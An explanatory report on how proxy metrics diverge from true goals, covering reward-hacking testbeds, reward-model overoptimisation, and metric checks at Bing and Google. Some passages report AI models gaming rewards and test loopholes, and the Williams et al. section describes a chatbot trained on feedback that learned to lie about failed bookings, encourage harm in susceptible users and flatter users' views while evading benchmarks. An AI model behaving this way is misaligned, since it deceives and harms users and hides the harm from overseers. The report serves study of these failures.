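# Deployed AI systems whose proxy metric was later checked against the real goal

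## How can anyone tell that a deployed system was optimising the wrong thing?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. Search engines, advertising systems, social media feeds, chatbots and coding assistants all depend on such metrics. Their makers want satisfied searchers, or programmers who finish more work, but they can count clicks, minutes watched, thumbs-up ratings and accepted lines of code. They train the system, rank its outputs or choose between its versions to raise these counts.

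The true objective is the goal behind the count. The company's dashboard displays only the proxy, so it will not show when the proxy no longer matches the objective. Someone has to check later, using a different measure that is closer to the objective. This reference measure might be a survey, a timed trial or a medical record. It is imperfect too, so every verdict on a deployed system compares the proxy with a better but still imperfect measure.

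### Why designers settle for a proxy

Some goals can't be measured directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of teacher effectiveness, which many US school districts infer from changes in students' test scores. There is no record of a teacher's real effectiveness to check the inference against. The paper also gives an example of plain measurement error, which is a different problem. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system totalled a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window, so two monthly salaries that arrived on March 30 and April 29 could count as one month's income. Better bookkeeping would fix that error, but it would not close the gap between a person's income and their social and economic position if income were used as a proxy for that position.

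Other goals can be measured but hardly move. A subscription service can see whether a member stays, but most product changes affect retention so little that only a very large experiment could detect the effect, as Chou (2026) explains from experience at Netflix in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*. (A "north star" is the industry's name for the metric that measures business success directly.) Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, and Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that single experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn already commonly involve more than a million. So teams turn to engagement, which responds faster. However, *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it tends to pick up movements in the long-term goal.

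Companies intend a new interface or algorithm to stay in place for years, but long experiments are hard to run. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that practitioners often make decisions using short-term results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, the final result is usually based on one or two weeks of data.

Training a language model also requires a score for every one of a huge number of outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people's true preferences are too expensive, noisy and hard to observe to serve this purpose. Developers therefore build a reward signal, a score that makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the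 developer rates them by the reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Developers usually use several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the signals' relative weights shape the resulting model. Optimisation pressure is how hard the developer optimises for these signals, and it rises with longer training, a larger model or a heavier weight on one signal.

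Companies use A/B tests to choose between finished versions of a system. In the simplest kind, which *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes from practice at Microsoft, the company randomly assigns each user either to the existing system (A) or to the same system with a new feature (B), then compares the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the feature. Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running more than 20,000 such experiments a year by 2020. An A/B test can show whether a feature raised clicks, but random assignment doesn't help determine whether clicks were worth raising.

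All this makes "the platform optimises clicks" an ambiguous sentence. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who wrote up a workshop with people from seven large platforms, distinguish four levels:

- the ranking formula, which may order posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, reply or linger (engagement-based ranking);
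- the launch decision, which typically rests on an experiment of one or two weeks;
- the team's goal over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a group that did not get the new features;
- the company's headline figure, such as daily active users.

A company can truthfully deny that clicks are its goal even if its ranking formula weights them heavily. Anyone who claims that a system optimised the wrong thing therefore has to specify the level they mean, such as the company's goal or the ranking formula.

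### Three forms a gap can take

In this hypothetical example, P is the proxy and O is the true objective. A video app has three versions, and someone can measure O directly for each, which never happens in practice. The scores below are invented, with the original version set at 100.

| Version | P (minutes watched) | O (value to viewers) |
|---|---|---|
| A, the original | 100 | 100 |
| B, after tuning for watch time | 150 | 105 |
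| C, after harder tuning | 200 | 90 |

Going from A to B produces a *shortfall*: P and O both rise, but O rises much less. Viewers are better off, and the company's mistake lies in the size of the gain. Anyone who took the 50 per cent rise in minutes for a 50 per cent rise in value would be wrong by a factor of ten. (This assumes the company expected value to grow roughly in step with minutes. Without some such expectation, "much less" has no meaning.)

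Between B and C there is a *misranking*. P puts C ahead and O puts B ahead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this idea exact. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies, meaning two ways of behaving, that P and O rank in opposite orders:

P(π) < P(π′) and O(π) > O(π′).

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values the rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen never produces such a reversal, so leaving something out is sometimes harmless. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once all policies are allowed, including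 those that act partly at random, P and O can avoid every reversal only if they are equivalent or one of them is constant. Almost any imperfect proxy therefore misranks some pair of policies in theory, and an investigation of a deployed system has to establish whether its tuning ever reached such a pair.

From A to C, P doubles and O falls below its starting level, which is a *decline under optimisation*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for this outcome. On their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward across the behaviour of some starting policy, and optimising the proxy must then leave the true reward below what that policy achieved. They require an initial correlation because designers choose metrics by looking at behaviour they already know. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed looks like a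 sensible proxy for short commutes because the two go together among ordinary human drivers.

Every decline involves a misranking, since P ranks C above A despite C's lower O score. A misranking can occur without a decline, because if C's O score were 102 instead of 90, P would still misrank B and C, but both would be better than the original. A shortfall implies neither a decline nor a misranking.

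What a study can find therefore depends on which versions it compares. A trial of A against B can reveal the shortfall but provides no information about C. If viewers see B and C side by side and prefer B, that reveals the misranking but doesn't show whether either version is worse than A. A study has to include A to establish a decline. Evidence for one form doesn't establish another. For example, if people in a survey would have chosen different posts from the ones at the top of their feed, that doesn't show that the feed made them worse off than they were before it existed.

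Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it. The idea goes back to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The law does not distinguish a disappointing gain from an outright loss. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) makes that distinction mathematically, by analysing how the expected value of the goal, O, changes as one selects for ever higher values of the proxy, P. In the weak case O stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. In the benign case O keeps rising even though its correlation with P among the selected options shrinks to zero. This happens, for instance, when the goal and the proxy's error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Among options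 that all score extremely high, small differences in P carry little information about O, but the group as a whole is still far better than average. Showing that a metric has stopped tracking the goal at the top of its range is therefore not enough to show that optimising it did harm.

### How a gap becomes measurable

In a testbed, an experimental environment, researchers set both the proxy reward and the true reward, so they can measure the gap by subtracting one from the other. Laboratory findings about optimisation pressure depend on being able to do this. Nobody has the true score for a deployed system, so researchers and companies have used four other ways to check the proxy.

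One way to check is to ask users. Surveys collect stated preferences, what people say they want, whereas clicks and viewing time are revealed preferences, what people's behaviour suggests they want. Surveys have the technical advantage that the platform can put them to a random sample of users, while a small fraction of users often produces most of the clicks and comments. Cunningham and colleagues separate questions about a single item ("is this item worth your time?") from questions about a person's overall experience. Item questions are good at exposing misranking. In a 2022 study of Twitter, people went through tweets from their own engagement-ranked timelines, and their wish to see more of the same type was 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets, a modest difference. Questions about overall satisfaction or well-being come closer to testing for decline, but ranking changes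 seldom shift the answers enough to be detected in a typical experiment, so a null result is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

A company can check its metric by withholding a change from a random group of users, or removing a feature for them, and tracking the results over a long period. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking formula for a random set of users, including the one that demoted clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on internal documents and a later book, report that after one month these users were more active by most metrics, viewing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. A launch test of the usual length could easily have favoured a change that reduced activity in the long run. Random assignment makes the causal claim strong, but the later measure was still activity. The experiment therefore shows that short-term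 use was a poor guide to long-term use, not whether users were happier.

One way to tell is to **measure the outcome that the proxy was meant to predict**. Sometimes this only requires waiting. A site that offers a 30-day free trial may use activity in the first few days to predict who will subscribe, and a month later it can count the subscribers. A company that has run many experiments can check them all together. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) sorts A/B tests into a grid by their short-term effect on the proxy and their long-term effect on the north star, the metric the company ultimately wants to improve. The grid makes it easy to spot changes that raised the proxy but lowered the north star.

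A good historical correlation between the proxy and the real goal cannot replace this check. In what medical statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes among patients, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that rule out the paradox. The hardest to meet is that, among people with the same proxy value, those who received the treatment do no worse than those who did not. Misleading headlines would violate this condition. Clicks usually go with interest, and misleading headlines raise clicks, but a reader who clicks on a misleading headline is worse served than one who clicks on an honest one.

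One sign is a visible failure that leads the developer to roll the system back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, although A/B tests had looked good. A rollback gives a direct comparison with the earlier version, and the people who judged the new version worse had good reason to keep it. But a rollback doesn't measure the size of the effect, and when several things changed at once, it can't show which metric caused the damage.

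### Natural experiments, and what counts as a case

Not all such checks are natural experiments in the strict sense. A natural experiment is a study of an event that the researcher did not arrange and that exposed some people but not others in a way resembling chance. *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* (de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic example, John Snow's work on cholera in London. One water company had moved its intake upstream and its rival had not. Houses in the same area got their water from one company or the other more or less at random, and deaths were lower among the first company's customers.

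Researchers define "natural experiment" differently. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, accept any event outside the researcher's control that divides a population by exposure, and find "as-if randomised" too hard to pin down. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, requires that the researcher neither design nor know the mechanism that assigns people to groups, and insists that natural and controlled experiments differ in kind rather than degree. An A/B test doesn't meet Titiunik's definition, because the company sets the odds of assignment itself. A rollback for all users at once fails even the looser definition, because it leaves no unexposed group. Several of the best-documented checks on deployed AI systems are randomised trials, and others are incident reports. A trial can support a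 claim about what caused an effect and how large it was, while an incident report mostly supports the claim that the makers looked again and judged the product worse.

A case is evidence about proxies in deployment only if it has a system in real use, an identifiable proxy, and a later reference measure closer to the true objective. The well-known boat that spun in circles collecting bonuses in a racing game, instead of following the course, doesn't qualify because the system wasn't in real use. A general complaint that social media harms people includes no specific proxy, and a company's private unease about clicks, without a survey or trial, lacks the reference measure. Facebook's experiment with its quality terms meets all three requirements, because it ran on a live feed and compared the proxy, activity after a month, with activity after two years.

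## What do experiments with a known true reward predict?

Most precise claims about how optimisation pressure affects a proxy come from testbeds, where researchers know the true reward because they set it. The three studies behind the best-known claims appeared between 2022 and 2024. Later groups have replicated some of the findings, extended others and found exceptions.

### Nine flawed rewards

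Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated environments. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. In the first environment, the agent drives a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it sets social-distancing rules for a population during COVID-19, with data from Austin, Texas. In the third, it doses insulin in a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, it plays the Atari game Riverraid, flying a plane over a river and shooting at enemies.

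Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy for each environment, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxy alone and measured how the true reward changed as they enlarged the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
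| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Wrong weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average velocity instead of commute time | Replacement | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity counts only near the merge | Narrowed scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for health costs | Wrong weight | No | No |
| COVID-19 | No political cost | Omission | Yes | Yes |
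| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | Replacement | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Replacement | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell at a phase transition, a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

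Wrong weights did damage in one case out of four, while omitting, replacing or narrowing part of the goal did damage in four out of five. The contrast is suggestive, but nine cases are very few. If the five failures fell at random among the nine proxies, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur one time in six. One of the harmless cases, the Riverraid agent with the wrong weight on smooth movement, is harmless only by the measure in the table. When Pan and colleagues trained that agent for longer instead of making it larger, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

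The glucose case depends on a debatable choice of goal. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the expected cost to a patient who is short of money, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Many people would call lower risk at a higher cost a success. When Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the simulator, they made patient health the true reward and chose a proxy that prioritized the price of insulin.

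### The car that stopped merging

In the best-known of the nine cases, the agent controls a car on a highway on-ramp, and simulated human drivers fill the highway. The designers want short commutes, but they reward high average velocity, which seems equivalent.

Agents with small networks merge onto the highway. The cars behind them brake a little, which lowers average velocity, but every car completes its trip. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp and keep it there. Highway traffic then no longer has to brake, and because there are many more cars on the highway than on the ramp, average velocity rises.

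Some invented numbers show why average speed rewards stopping the car on the ramp. Suppose there are twenty cars, one of them on the ramp. If that car merges, all twenty travel at 90 km/h. If it stops, the other nineteen travel at 100 km/h and the average speed, which is the proxy, is 95 km/h, an improvement of more than 5 per cent. But the stopped car's commute grows for as long as the simulation runs, which raises the average commute time.

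An engineer who tested only small networks would have seen the reward work. The larger networks switched to a different behavior rather than merging slightly worse, which is why Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating a trend will not catch every such failure. The COVID-19 agent changed in a similar way. Larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals showed any strain, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But this meant restricting people who could see no emergency, and the proxy did not include the political cost of doing so.

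Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the Riverraid variant that rewarded survival without shooting, agents with larger networks flew better, lasted longer and gained game points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy and true rewards rose together.

### Does a good correlation beforehand help?

Pan and colleagues checked whether the failures came only from proxies that were obviously bad to begin with. They computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, once for an agent from the first 1 per cent of training and once for the agent with the highest proxy score. In most cases that ended badly, the correlation was clearly positive at both points, though lower after training.

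The merging car was the exception. Its proxy correlated negatively with the true reward, so the most famous example is poor evidence that good proxies fail. The correlation was also somewhat informative across the cases, since the pairs with very high correlation showed no reward hacking and the pair with negative correlation showed the most.

Better evidence comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who reran the traffic, pandemic and glucose settings and added a language model and a small grid game about watering tomatoes. In all five, proxy and true reward were positively correlated under an ordinary starting policy, but training on the proxy without restraint took the true reward far below that policy's level. It fell from −2.28 thousand to −57.38 thousand in traffic, from −12.26 to −29.57 in the pandemic, and from −72.6 thousand to −599.0 thousand in glucose control.

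The traffic correlation is positive here and negative in the earlier merging experiment because it depends on the driving behaviour used to measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues measured it moment by moment under a policy modelled on human drivers, who almost never park on an on-ramp. The same experiments show that the decline is avoidable. Agents trained on the same proxies beat the starting policy in all three simulations when they were penalised for visiting situations that the starting policy rarely reached.

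In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that a model began to exploit irrelevant features sooner when those features went together with good answers early in training. Their testbed, CHERRL, uses an AI judge that grades answers against a written rubric. They gave a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and trained a small language model on the grade plus the bonus. The grade without the bonus served as the true reward. The model began to exploit a feature with no real link to quality (an odds ratio of 1.02) at step 68, but took until step 478 to exploit one that good answers tended to lack (0.53). Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come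 with them.

### How much warning is there?

Since nobody can observe the true reward in deployment, Pan and colleagues tested whether a detector could spot a misbehaving agent without it. They gave each detector a trusted agent of moderate ability and measured how far the unknown agent's choices differed from the trusted agent's in the same situations. A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen misbehaving agent as more anomalous than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

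The detectors' results varied widely by task. The one that averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence over a run scored 88.9 per cent on a highway bottleneck, 52.7 per cent on the merging problem and 45.2 per cent on COVID-19. Another, which used the range of the Hellinger distance, scored 88.1 per cent on COVID-19 but only 57.1 per cent when the proxy counted velocity only near the merge. All three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one test, and an operator would have to pick one before knowing which failure was coming. These percentages are rough because each test set held only 10 to 23 agents.

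Later work is more encouraging, in that the onset of exploitation is not always abrupt. In CHERRL, the proxy kept climbing while the clean grade fell or stalled in six of eight settings. The exploitation built up gradually, so the researchers had to date its onset to an interval rather than a single step. Once it began, it could still spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers using the shortcut grew by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 training steps. An AI agent that compared early and late training logs dated the onset to within 20 steps on average, while two simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Because the agent's method needs logs from later in training, it is better suited to diagnosing exploitation afterwards than to warning of it.

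The other way concerns what an observer looks at. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models on coding problems where the reward came from a test suite with three known loopholes. Before sustained cheating appeared, the models became better at predicting what the tests would accept and began to reason about exploits. Questioning a model during training may therefore give some warning even when its scores give none.

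### How far can one push against a learned reward?

The proxies so far were formulas that people wrote by hand. Developers usually train chatbots against a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Measuring the effects of optimising against it would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by replacing the humans with a large reward model.

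The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model during the process.

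They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so a larger n means more pressure. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To put a number on how far either method had moved the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n it has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, with the natural logarithm. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score R, counted from zero at the start:

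best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it curves back down. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score is d − 0.1d². Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where the score peaks at 2.5. At d = 7 the score is down to 2.1, the same as at d = 3. It falls to zero at d = 10 and −2.4 at d = 12, while the proxy score keeps rising.

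Between d = 5 and d = 10, the proxy misranks versions by scoring later ones above the best one, though they are still better than the original. Decline under optimisation, where versions become worse than the original, starts only past d = 10. Researchers who compared the version at d = 7 with the original would find a real improvement and might never notice that the true reward had already peaked.

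The constants are only illustrative. A d of 5 means a KL divergence of 25, and reaching it with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per question. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10, and saw the true reward rise and then fall, though with different constants. They had chosen the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, so the larger run tested the formula, which still fit. Constants also do not carry over between the two formulas. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reinforcement learning curve would not peak until d was about 8,100.

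Random error in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but would not make it fall. If quality and error both follow bell curves and vary equally, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy and never turns down. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to optimisation producing kinds of answer that were absent from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

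Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and more preference data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. More surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the traffic and COVID-19 experiments, where larger agents found new ways to cheat. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and suspected their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose.

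### What has held up since 2022?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. The "true" score was GPT-4's verdict on which answer was better, which is itself a stand-in for human judgement.

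Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how far more preference data moves the peak. In their theory, two things limit the gain in true reward: K, the KL divergence that the designer allows, and M, the number of comparisons behind the proxy. The gain cannot exceed

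σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons hold too little information to make further movement worthwhile, and the designer risks over-optimising. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent. The measured peaks fitted this form closely, explaining 99.2 per cent of the variation for their smallest proxy against 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A plain log M did almost as well there (99.0 per cent), so the experiment establishes diminishing returns more firmly than it establishes the square root.

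Individual curves are less regular than the formulas suggest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports best-of-n runs in which the true reward fell from the start, and others in which it fell or stayed flat over most of the range, then rose sharply at large n. A team that stopped increasing n when the true reward fell or stalled would have missed that later rise.

Three papers support the claim that more pressure widens the gap. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that the harm from an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty for drifting from the original model is loosened. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden one. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between the two in models from 1.5 billion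 to 14 billion parameters. They attribute this to a failure to explore, in which the models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit early and stuck with it before they came across the safe strategy. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes the same divergence in a search agent that earned points for searching a lot and for answers that looked well sourced. At one stage its training score had risen to about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

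Reward hacking is not inevitable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight off-the-shelf models by reinforcement learning with an exploitable reward, and only two learned to exploit it. But after fine-tuning on data that included examples of cheating, models that had not exploited the reward learned to cheat within 100 steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that some errors in a reward are harmless and a few speed up learning, depending on the starting model and the training method.

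All the experiments with gold models are limited because a gold reward model is itself a flawed network, and it probably resembles its proxies more than a person does. Laidlaw and colleagues declined to train a language model directly on their "true" reward because enough optimization could exploit that reward too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. In deployed systems, that gap may be larger than the one between the proxy and the labellers' choices.

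### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot company can collect thumbs-up ratings for free, and training on them makes the reward depend on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the possible effects of this training. The experiments were published five months before OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

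They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, and then repeated the process. There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
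- In booking chats, the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Users who were undecided about a harmful action rated the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, including extreme ones.

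Every user in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy chats with a mixed population in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when gameable users were just 2 per cent of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held when the notes no longer called anyone gullible.

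If the chatbot treated everyone alike, giving harmful advice would lose it the approval of 98 per cent of users. Once a cue distinguishes these users from the rest, the chatbot can please both groups, and it must treat them differently to earn the highest possible reward. The average rating then rises without showing who is being harmed.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour either. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to change the behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the booking chats it stopped the lying, but the chatbot began steering users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

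All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harm. The experiments therefore show that training can teach a chatbot to exploit such users if they exist and the chatbot can recognise them. The experiments don't estimate how many real users are like that, or how real users would rate the same replies a month later.

### Six predictions for deployed systems

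1. The true reward can peak and then fall while the proxy keeps rising.
2. More optimisation pressure widens the gap between proxy and true reward. The evidence is firmer for longer or harder training than for larger models.
3. The fall can be sudden, with a change in the kind of behaviour, so that results from weaker versions give little warning.
4. A good correlation between proxy and true reward beforehand does not protect the true reward once optimisation begins.
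5. Leaving out or replacing part of the goal is more harmful than giving that part the wrong weight. This rests on nine hand-built proxies and has the thinnest support of the six.
6. Training on user approval can produce behaviour aimed at susceptible users, which average ratings may hide.

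## What happened when search, advertising and health care metrics were checked?

People largely agree on the true objective of some deployed systems. A search engine should help people find what they are looking for, and a programme of extra care for very sick patients should reach the sickest ones. Researchers can therefore check the proxies in these systems without first settling what users want.

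### A bug that raised revenue

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once made the search results very poor. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. The broken version therefore looked like a large improvement on two of the Bing executives' top goals at the time, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search.

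People who got bad results had to search again, which raised the number of queries. The ads looked better next to these results, so people clicked on more ads. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money until its customers go elsewhere.

The bug exposed a misranking, since both metrics put the broken version ahead of the working one. The broken version was also worse than the original, as in a decline under optimisation, but nobody had tuned Bing to produce it. Still, a team that launched whatever raised queries and revenue would have shipped it, and a strong enough learning system trained on those metrics might learn to produce similar rankings. Harry Shum, who ran Bing's research and development, said in his introduction to Craswell and Radlinski's post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* that once the machine learning is powerful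 enough, the choice of surrogate measure strongly influences the results users get.

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is useless as a metric in an A/B test because the experimenters decide how many each group gets. Queries per session is ambiguous, since more queries may mean that people are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. The remaining factor, sessions per user, should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Bing made it a key part of the criterion for judging experiments.

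The total number of queries can mislead because it can rise when search results get worse. Suppose a user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20. After the ranking gets worse, the user comes back only nine times but needs an average of 2.5 queries per session, for a total of 22.5. Queries have risen by 12.5 per cent, while visits have fallen by 10 per cent.

The better metric, sessions per user, is harder to measure precisely. Normally an experiment gives more precise estimates the longer it runs, because more users enter it. But differences in sessions between users also grow with time, which cancels most of the gain. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error on the percentage change hardly shrank over a month, so a team that wants more precision has to put more users into the experiment each day.

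### What a worse ranking did over 47 days

Kohavi and colleagues do not report how the bug affected sessions per user. Better evidence for that metric comes from an experiment that deliberately made search results worse. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) studied 2.2 million users of a commercial search engine for 47 days in early 2011. About half of them got an older, inferior ranking algorithm. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) identify the search engine as Bing in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, their report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

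On the first day, the group with the worse ranking made 3.66 distinct queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group. Sessions per user should have fallen, but they rose for three days before they began to drop. The drop did not become statistically significant for almost two weeks, so a one-week test would have missed it. The query success rate, however, fell as soon as the ranking got worse. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds.

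The average effect was small: users with the worse ranking were active on 4.500 days instead of 4.515, partly because many common queries still returned the same top results. To measure the effect of actually seeing bad results, Song and colleagues selected about 5,000 users in each group who first made one of roughly 450 badly affected queries after the third week. Those with the worse ranking had about 5 per cent fewer sessions within days, and 20 per cent fewer when the gap was largest.

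The users' total queries rose for about a week and then fell below the control group's. The metric that had favoured the worse ranking would therefore eventually have counted against it, at least for these users. The share of their queries that were navigational, meaning that they only wanted to get to a known site, rose from about 40 per cent to as much as 64 per cent. They kept using the engine for easy searches and may have done the hard ones elsewhere.

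### How Google measured what ads teach people

Showing more ads usually brings in more clicks right away. But people who keep seeing useless ads may learn to ignore all ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. An ordinary A/B test is too short to detect this.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the same test for months does not solve the problem either, because the immediate effect of showing more ads changes with the season and with other updates to the system. Even a small change in that effect can hide the learning effect.

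Their first solution was to add a period at the end in which both groups see the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what the two groups saw earlier. This works, but it gives no answer until the experiment is over, which can take months.

So they added a third group. Google usually identifies users in these experiments by cookies, small files that mark a browser. Each day the researchers drew a fresh random set of cookies and showed them the new ads for that day only. These users had nearly always seen the usual ads before. With invented click numbers, the comparison looks like this:

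| Group | Ads today | Ads in earlier weeks | Ad clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual number | Usual number | 100 |
| Fresh draw each day | More | Usual number | 108 |
| Fixed group | More | More | 95 |

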